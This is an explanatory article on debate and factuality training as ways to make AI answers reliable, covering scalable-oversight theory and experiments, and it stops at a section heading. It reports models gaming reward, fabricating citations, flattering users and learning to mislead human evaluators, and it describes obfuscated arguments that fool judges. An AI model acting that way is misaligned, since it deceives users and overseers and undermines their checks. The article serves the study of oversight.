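# Debate and factuality training as ways to make AI answers more reliable

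## Why fluent AI answers can be false, and what the two methods change

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Assistants such as ChatGPT are language models with further training in answering questions, and their answers read just as smoothly when they are wrong as when they are right. A confident statement that is false or unsupported is called a hallucination. Two families of methods aim to make answers more accurate and easier to check. In debate, models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, either a person or another model, and the judge's verdict either guides a reader or serves as a signal for further training. In factuality training, developers fine-tune a model on signals that mark which of its claims the evidence supports, or on rewards that favor admitting ignorance over guessing. Both respond to a flaw in the usual training of assistants, which rewards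 answers for looking right to whoever rates them.

### Four properties of an answer

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which were all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

The answer "3 July" is false. It is also poorly calibrated, meaning that the confidence it expresses doesn't match how often the model is right. The model was asked to give the birthday only if it knew it, so a bare date amounts to a claim of near certainty, yet all three of its answers were wrong. The answer is checkable, though, because it is short and specific, and anyone who can reach a record of the birth can verify it immediately.

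Honesty is harder to judge. An answer is honest if it matches what the model has learned, even if what it learned is false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures this by asking a model the same question several times in neutral terms and treating a consistent reply as its belief. The question is then put in a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something else, such as a request for a press statement. An answer that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. If the neutral replies are inconsistent, there is no belief to contradict, so the test records no lie. By that standard "3 July" is not a lie, although it doesn't report anything the model had learned. The model could have given an honest answer, such as "I don't know", or a true one, such as "some time in autumn".

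The difference between accuracy and honesty also appears when many models are compared. Ren and colleagues tested 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are old, but a test of factual knowledge still cannot stand in for a test of honesty.

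### How developers make an assistant

Developers first pretrain the program by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts each next word well. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Pretraining rewards similarity to the text, and a false sentence in a familiar form can be about as likely as a true one. Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors would remain even if every training sentence were true.

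Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on prompts paired with good responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, let it write responses, rate them, and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. In this stage, researchers call the model the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for producing answers. Training pushes the policy to increase a number called the *reward*. The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether an answer is right.

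Having people rate every response would cost too much, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect a limited set of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to imitate them. They then use the reward model's scores as the reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the ratings come from a language model.

How strongly a flaw in the ratings affects the finished model depends on how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for an idealised version in which training maximises reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The trained policy then gives response *y* to prompt *x* with probability

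$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π_base is the starting model's probability for that response, *r* is the reward, and β measures how hard the training optimises. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the starting model corrects it half the time and goes along with it half the time. If going along earns one unit more of reward, the trained model goes along 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. A modest lean in the ratings has become a near-constant habit.

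Reward models often score agreement with a user's error above a correction. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the best-scoring response from larger samples made agreement more frequent. The same optimisation made agreement less frequent on the other prompts, where the ratings favoured the truth, so the fault lies in the ratings.

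### When ratings reward convincing errors

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how it is measured while the intended quality stalls or falls. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems with definite right answers, using a weaker model as judge and keeping the reference answers out of the training. When the judge had to rely on the solution alone, the share of correct answers peaked at about 73% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The model had found wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

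The best-known experiment on whether people fall for the same thing is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a stated problem. For the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on human verdicts on such arguments, and a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest of the available tests, which imitates the quick checks that people run.

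Thirty-five freelancers evaluated answers to reading questions, with three minutes for each question, and 10 students of computing or engineering evaluated programs, with ten minutes for each program. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts. In all three set-ups, they approved more of the answers from after RLHF, though these were barely more likely to be correct.

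| Set-up | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

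This result now looks like weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, though many readers took it as proof. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading task had been close to impossible. The passages were cut so short in training that some 86–88% of the questions had no determinable answer, and the reward models received the question, the options and the argument but none of the passage. When the policy cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, training can improve little except persuasiveness. Chandna and colleagues then reran the set-up with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and replaced the old base model with a newer one. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, and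 the reward hacking disappeared. It did not return when they put the missing-passage problem back and kept their other changes, although the model then learned very little. This suggests that the original result depended on more than the missing passages.

The rerun is limited because it covers only one of three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, and because truncation was milder in the programming task (about a third of the problem statements). Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, since hurried people do not read long sources either. It seems fair to conclude that the human measurements are sound for the models tested, and that those models came out of a training set-up in which the scorer had no access to the evidence. The experiment cannot show how often this happens in normal pipelines.

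*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also supports the general worry. It studied small models that earlier work had trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction in a simulated shop. When the model had no information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. Its statements no longer followed its internal probabilities for the facts, which had not become correspondingly less accurate. In the terms above, the training reduced honesty more than knowledge. The reward was user satisfaction and the models were small, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in a commercial assistant.

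In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI thinks probably strengthened this behavior. The new version had looked good in standard evaluations, and the users who tried it before release had liked it.

An AI answer can also look checkable because it cites sources that don't exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve openly available models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% in models with further training. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the works exist, rated the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because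 it contained more citations. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", since a plain tendency to follow instructions would produce the same pattern, and only an experiment that varies the reward could distinguish the two explanations. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with explanations. If an evaluator rewards reasoning for looking logical, a confident fake explanation earns a higher reward than an admission of doubt.

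Readers do not correct for this on their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of science and logic questions with an assistant that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When the correct answer was revealed after each conversation, people sided with the right assistant 67% of the time and the wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. People who rate answers for training usually do not get such feedback either.

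### Two changes to the training signal

In ordinary training, the judge's only information about an answer comes from the policy being rewarded for it. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for getting the judge to reject the answer. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, the same model writes a solution in one role and a critique of it in another. The judge votes eight times, and each role's reward is its share of the votes. For example, if six votes favour the solution, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Debate relies on flaws being easier to recognise once someone has pointed them out, since the judge is no more capable than before. A critic can also win by exploiting the judge's own errors, which is known as judge hacking.

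Factuality training changes how answers are scored. The standard reward is a single number for overall quality, and Lin, Gao and colleagues observe in *FLAME* that it tends to favour longer and more detailed answers, which contain more false claims. For questions of fact, they add a separate reward for the percentage of an answer's individual claims that are correct, judged against retrieved documents. Other versions change the score for "I don't know", because a rule that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" always favours a guess. Factuality scores need something to check the claims against, so they suit a biography better than an open research question. Debate is most promising for questions to which nobody has a reference answer.

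Debate can also be used without training. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer can have two models argue about it before making up their mind. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) separate this use from training and explain why evidence that debate works for one doesn't show that it works for the other. For someone checking an answer, it is enough that the debate makes them right more often. In training, the model must get more reward for telling the truth than for saying something false, and an accurate judge doesn't guarantee this. Their example is a judge who believes whatever the model asserts. Current models choose the correct side of easy questions more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score well on them. But it would be useless for training, because the model would get the same reward for lying as for telling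 the truth.

They therefore propose to measure the difference

$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

where *p*_true is the probability the judge gives the correct answer when the model argues for it, and *p*_false is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer when the model argues for that. A judge who believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6 gives a difference of about 0.29. The credulous judge gives zero. For a debate in which two equally able models present their arguments at the same time, this measure and the judge's accuracy amount to the same thing. For consultancy, the common comparison condition in which one model argues to the judge without an opponent, they do not.

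Even a favourable difference reflects the models before training, and training changes them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. This includes showing that training has come close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could gain by arguing differently. Evidence for such a claim has to come from training runs. The paper's basic argument also covers only settings where a few mistakes are tolerable and training can continue during use.

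*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding in its title for debate at answering time. Kenton and colleagues (2026) also used a weaker AI model as judge, but during training, where a critic's arguments kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer than in training without a critic. These results do not contradict each other, because the experiments differ in more than the use of debate. A weak AI judge that gains little from reading a single debate may still provide a better training signal when a critic is present.

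## The debate game and the argument that honesty should win

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models by debate. They wanted a way to supervise a model on questions that the supervisor can neither answer nor judge answers to. A second model can criticize the first model's answer, but one criticism may not be enough because it can also be hard to assess. The first model can then reply, and the exchange can continue until the two disagree about something simple enough for a person to check.

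### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. Both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, which makes the game *zero-sum*.

In an example from the paper, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The game ends when a debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. A debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

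This rule keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is a tree of every point and every chain of replies to it, and a debate follows only one branch. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a beginner cannot tell whether a professional's opening move is good but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game. If both play as well as possible, the result is evidence about the opening move.

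In training, one model plays both sides, which is called self-play, so its opponent gets stronger as it gets better at arguing. Neither side has to defend a falsehood, since each chooses its own answer. After training, developers can drop the debate and use only the opening answer, because the model has learned to choose answers it can defend against objections. Where human judges are too expensive, another model can learn to predict their verdicts, much as a reward model does in RLHF.

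### Why a lie should be harder to defend

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions but not others. It holds only if several premises are true.

One argument that honesty should win is that a debater defending a false answer has to give reasons, and if the opponent keeps asking for the reasons behind those reasons, some small claim must eventually be false, which isn't so for a true answer. This clearly holds for a calculation. It holds less clearly for a conclusion that rests on many weak pieces of evidence, where each piece may be accurate and the mistake lies in how the debater weighs them. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debater should state how confident it is in each point, so that the opponent can attack overconfidence.

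The opponent must also be able to find the weak spot. Self-play helps because it gives both sides the same abilities, but an equally able opponent can still fail to find the lie.

The judge has to recognise the false piece when a debater points to it, and must decide the debate on that piece even if the liar's other points were persuasive. People may fail at this, for instance by favouring what they already believe.

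The opponent also needs a reason to expose the lie, which is why the game is zero-sum. If both debaters could earn more by agreeing, they could settle on a consistent falsehood and share the reward.

Finally, training has to find the honest strategy and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe how training might move away from it. Once both sides learn to be honest, they no longer meet lies and may forget how to refute them, so a side that starts lying again can win easily. Training also only approximates the best play, and Irving and colleagues have no proof that a model that plays almost optimally is almost honest.

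"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, which the debaters could see and the judge, a small image classifier, could not. An honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the games with six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the dishonest debater could change its digit during the game, the honest one won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, and they chose their moves by testing thousands of possible continuations on the judge itself. The experiment therefore supports the claim that honesty should win in a game where the evidence cannot be faked and both sides search well, but it is weak evidence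 about arguments in words.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Adding up a long list of numbers illustrates how the game could let a weak judge check a lot of work. Suppose 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, but a debater claims the total is 50,008. The rules require the debater to give a sum for each half of the list, and the two sums must add up to the claimed total. The true sums are 24,600 and 25,400. The debater might give 24,600 and 25,408, or split the error and give 24,603 and 25,405. At least one sum must be wrong, because the correct ones add up to 50,000.

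The opponent has also added up the list, so it points to a half whose sum is wrong. The debater must then split those 512 numbers into two groups of 256 and give a sum for each, and again at least one sum is wrong. After ten halvings, a single number is left. The debater has claimed that this number is, for example, 58, but the judge looks at the list and finds 50. In total, the judge has done ten additions and looked up one number.

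If the first total had been correct, the debater could have given true sums in every round, and the debate would have ended at a correct number whichever sums the opponent disputed. The honest side therefore wins whether it is defending a correct total or challenging a wrong one. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round for the judge. If one of 1,024 numbers is wrong, a judge who checks one at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Debate works because the opponent knows where the error is and can direct the judge to it.

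Halving works for any step-by-step computation. The debater states what the computer's memory contains halfway through the run, the opponent says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. One hundred halvings reduce a run of 2^100 steps, which no computer could finish, to a single step.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a name for what this reaches. A *polynomial-time* judge is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows in the same moderate way, however long it has to run. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under whom best play in the debate game gives the right answer. The proof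 uses a standard theorem by which the answer to any such problem is "yes" exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that the judge accepts. The formula means that the first debater has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies (*x*₁), the first debater has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the judge accepts. Without debaters, the judge can settle only problems it can solve itself in polynomial time. With a single model that proposes a solution, the judge can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, the class called NP. Mathematicians widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than either class.

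The theorem describes an ideal debate, in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, the judge never makes a mistake, and anything a debater reveals of a source must be genuine. Randomness is another problem, because if each step of a simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can pick outcomes that are individually plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

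Under the same ideal conditions, the judge has to read remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *Debate Query Complexity* as the smallest number of bits of the question and the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. They treat a computation as a network of *s* simple logic gates, each of which has two inputs and one output. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then reads its output and two inputs. For a problem *f* that such a network solves,

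$$\text{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 s + 3$$

No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one in the light of those before, can arrive at no more than about 2^*k* different places. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge therefore has to read at least log₂ *n* of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the trick to the judge's own work, with one debater writing out the judge's calculation and the other pointing to an error in it. This proves that everything an efficient ideal debate can decide, it can decide with a number of readings proportional to log *n*. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint of moderate length for each length of question.)

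By the paper's estimate, a question of a million bits takes at least around 20 readings. The paper's upper bound is close to that minimum only when the network is about as large as the question. A network of a trillion gates would need about 43 readings, which is still very few. But this count leaves out how much the debaters have to write and how hard each bit is to judge. The result also assumes debaters of unlimited power, and the paper lists whether it holds without that assumption as an open problem.

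### Obfuscated arguments

In the sum, the opponent could find the false half by adding it up. Many false arguments cannot be searched this way, and Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in 2020 that this had become the main obstacle in their experiments with human debaters. In these experiments, people debated physics problems before judges who knew little physics. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, they countered evasive answers with a strict format of claims and objections. To counter debaters who changed the meaning of their words during the debate, they introduced *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved at the moment of the original statement. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, their name for long chains of plausible steps with an error that neither side can locate.

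Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. The question is whether it has any factors apart from one and itself. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that it does, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that there is no factor below *X* and no factor above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, because finding out would mean factoring the number, and cryptography relies on that being infeasible. It can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can make the same objection to the honest proof.

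Anyone can build such an argument for any false claim *F* by choosing a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserting both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of them is false: the first if *A* is false, the second if *A* is true. Someone who doesn't know whether *A* is true cannot tell which. The debater can then support each assertion in the same way with another uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one.

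To the judge, this looks just like a long, honest argument under attack from a dishonest opponent. In both cases, one side says the argument is sound and the other says it contains an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and will still be correct 1,023 times out of 1,024 if it is not.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool anyone in practice, since the honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than finding factors. The physics debates worried them more, because there they could build obfuscated arguments for every problem they had been studying and saw no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones. Some honest arguments ran to about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out, and judges often had to be 99% sure of a small point to favour the right side. Their evidence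 is informal, though. It comes from a small group of debaters, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

The problem undoes most of the PSPACE result. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which have proofs of moderate length that a checker with access to random numbers can verify. An expert often knows something for reasons that don't take this form, such as a feel for which approach to a problem will work. If the only argument a layperson can follow is long and structured differently from the expert's own reasoning, the expert may not be able to spot an error in it.

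### Writing out the whole argument

One repair, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to have the first debater write out every step of its reasoning, with each step short enough for a person to assess. The opponent checks the steps one by one and points to a wrong one, and the judge looks only at that step. The first debater cannot hide an error, because finding it takes little more work than doing the original reasoning. For a computation of *T* steps, the honest side needs work that grows as *T* log *T*, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge.

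This version also allows for disagreement among people. In the paper's example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. When it leaves one out, it states the probability that a person would agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If the opponent objects, a number of people are asked whether the study is flawed. The model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise the opponent wins.

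The guarantee then depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*: if no probability of a human verdict shifts by more than δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K*δ. The number of judgements needed grows with *K*², and it can be large even when it is constant. With the constants printed in the protocol, even *K* = 1 requires roughly 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. The theorem therefore shows how the number of judgements grows, but it isn't a guide to how many to plan for in practice.

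The larger limitation is that the full argument must be short enough to write down. In ideal debate, a judge could settle a dispute about a computation too long for anyone to carry out. Here the debater has to produce the entire computation, so the method cannot establish a conclusion that has no such written argument. The proof also assumes that both debaters can accurately predict what people would say about each step.

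### Probabilities in place of accusations

The second repair brings back the splitting of claims but changes the opponent's job. In a protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one side, the *prover*, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other side, the *estimator*, never has to say where the error is. It only gives probabilities. At the start it estimates how likely a "yes" is to be the correct answer, and the prover earns a small reward if its own answer matches a random draw from that estimate. Each round then begins with a claim to which the estimator has already given a probability:

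1. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right.
2. It splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
4. A computer draws a set of true and false values from these probabilities and works out whether the claim would then hold.
5. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong. The size of the payment is the gap between the outcome and the old probability, and the estimator's payoff is the exact opposite.
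6. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.9, and its probabilities for the subclaims now imply 0.5. Before any weighting, a prover that said "too high" gains 0.4 on average, and one that said "too low" loses 0.4. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

An obfuscated argument earns the prover almost nothing under these rules. If the argument has four subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which, the estimator answers that exactly one is false and that each has a 25% chance of being false. The prover picks one at random, and it is true three times out of four, as the estimator predicted. The prover cannot tell whether the estimator's probability for a given subclaim is too high or too low, so it gains nothing on average.

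An honest prover must also be able to win against an estimator that lies, and for this its argument has to be *stable*. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability ε of having the wrong value. The argument is ρ-stable if, however these errors are arranged,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If eight of twelve studies favour the drug and four do not, overturning two of the eight at random removes the majority. Each favourable study then has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A chain of twelve steps that must all hold breaks if one step fails. If that step is picked at random, each step has only a one-in-twelve chance of being wrong, so ρ is 12. A lying estimator could be badly wrong about the conclusion of such a chain and only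 slightly wrong about each step, which makes it hard to catch. A long mathematical proof has this form even when it is correct.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from each round to the next. If the estimator lies, its lie must sooner or later clash with a truthful estimate or with the human judgement at the end, and the reward in that round outweighs everything an honest prover has lost before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that with *d* rounds of splitting, a prover that knows the answers to its own subclaims and has a stable argument can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for every strategy of the prover there is an estimator that holds it to

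$$\text{average payoff} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η can be made small by giving the estimator more computing power. A prover that answers correctly half the time therefore gets at most about half of what an honest one can earn. It follows that if the prover settles on its strategy first, the estimator then plays its best reply and nearly all questions have stable arguments, the prover does best by answering almost every question correctly.

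The second bound doesn't require stability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concludes from this that when a question has no stable argument, the protocol gives no answer instead of a false one. The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities of the subclaims. The last three of the paper's current authors found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim, as above.

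The small guaranteed reward and the amount of computation are both concerns for training. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/4,096, and a useful signal takes on the order of a thousand debates. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. For eight subclaims, that factor is almost 17 million. The actual work could be much less than the bound. Still, *q* has to stay small, even though the savings over checking everything come from arguments in which ρ is much smaller than *q*. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for building one requires the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and the proof doesn't show whether ordinary training would find anything similar.

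Barnes, who had originally described obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the mathematics but not persuaded that it solves the problem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she pointed out that the protocol does not handle the original examples. The difficulty had always been telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting both. Irving largely agreed in the same discussion, and added that the estimator must have access to whatever the prover knows, which is plausible when both are the same model but fails when the prover is stronger.

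Barnes's objection seems right, but the protocol still achieves something narrower. Lying no longer helps a debater win, though the protocol also fails to establish true claims that nobody can support with enough separate evidence. How many true claims are lost this way depends on the subject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims with proof-checking software and keeping debate for questions that rest on many imperfect observations, such as those of medicine. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they have not shown that most questions have stable arguments.

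Under a related condition, the opponent may be unnecessary. Computer scientists have known since 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of anything in PSPACE, as long as the problem has a precise mathematical definition. That result fails when the computation consults a black box, such as human judgement, but the theorem about debate still holds, which is the theoretical reason for having two debaters. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They construct single-prover proofs for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers is wrong. If a computation tolerates 1% of wrong answers, the judge only needs to detect when more than 1% are wrong, and 300 random checks would then find a wrong answer with a probability of about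 95%. The prover must also show that it asked the right questions, which requires further techniques and a formal description of the task. This method, too, can't handle a chain of reasoning in which a single error makes the result wrong.

### A small test of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with the prover-estimator protocol and did not get the behaviour the theory predicts. Both roles started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test on passages that are often several thousand words long. Two stronger commercial models replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote whether the final subclaims were true.

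Guan and Hou trained the system for up to 100 rounds. In each round, they adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to these verdicts, and every fifth round they updated the prover by reinforcement learning. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative, and a standard measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the starting model remained almost flat. In a sample debate from a run with a model three times the size, the subclaims were barely relevant to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage. A run with an eight-billion-parameter model, which took four days for 120 rounds, did no better.

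Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. They argue that a game may have an honest equilibrium that training by small adjustments cannot reach. The worry is reasonable, and the tiny rewards in the theorem give it some support, but their experiment can't establish it. They name small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes of the failure. The theorem applies to a prover that knows the answers to its own subclaims and an estimator that plays close to its best reply, and a model that cannot write a relevant subclaim meets neither condition. The prover also hardly changed during training, so the experiment couldn't show where training leads. The rewards differed from those in the theory because the estimator learned from the verdicts of stronger models and not from the prover's losses. None of the debates contained a deliberately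 obfuscated argument, so the experiment didn't test the protocol's main purpose.

Experiments on a model with one billion parameters can show that these rewards do not by themselves teach the skill of breaking up a claim, and that noisy verdicts at the end of a debate make learning harder. The larger runs, at eight billion parameters, extend this only a little, because debate is meant to supervise far larger models. For a more informative next attempt, Guan and Hou propose collecting subclaims that do follow from the main claim, training the estimator on them until its probabilities are reliable, and only then letting the prover learn against it.

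## Experiments in which people judge debates

Debate with human judges can only work if hearing both sides helps people answer correctly more often. Since 2022, several research groups have tested this on questions with known answers. Their results range from no effect to accuracy gains of almost 30 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from what the judge can see and what the researchers compare debate with.

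### Two answers and a judge who knows less

Debate is meant to help people judge systems that know more than any human, but researchers can't test it directly on such systems because nobody can grade their answers. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the usual substitute, called sandwiching. Researchers choose questions that an expert can answer and the judge can't, give the judge help from an expert who may be lying, and measure how close the judge gets to expert accuracy.

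In most of these experiments, the experts know more than the judge because they can read a text that the judge can't. The questions come from QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou also used, and are about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Debaters who have the story can quote from it, and software marks the quotes that are genuine. The judge chooses between the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time. The experimenters assign one answer to each debater, so one side always has to defend the wrong one, whereas in the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater picks its own answer.

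The standard comparison for debate is consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a worst case of RLHF. In *assigned* consultancy, the form used in that paper, a coin toss decides whether the single expert argues for the right answer or the wrong one. In *open* consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for.

A win over one of these means much less than a win over the other. Suppose the consultant argues for the right answer on a share *a* of the questions, and the judge agrees with it at a rate of *w*_right when it is right and *w*_wrong when it is wrong. Then

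$$\text{accuracy} = a\,w_{\text{right}} + (1-a)(1-w_{\text{wrong}})$$

In assigned consultancy, the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time (*a* = 1/2), so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the same judge scores as well as the model does, for example 75%. If debate beats assigned consultancy, that shows that an opponent protects the judge from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. But debate might still be no better than asking a good model and believing it. It might not even be better than no help, since a consultant arguing for the wrong answer can make judges less accurate than they would be on their own. To compare debate with no help, researchers also need to measure how accurately the judges answer unaided.

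### From no effect to a ten-point lead

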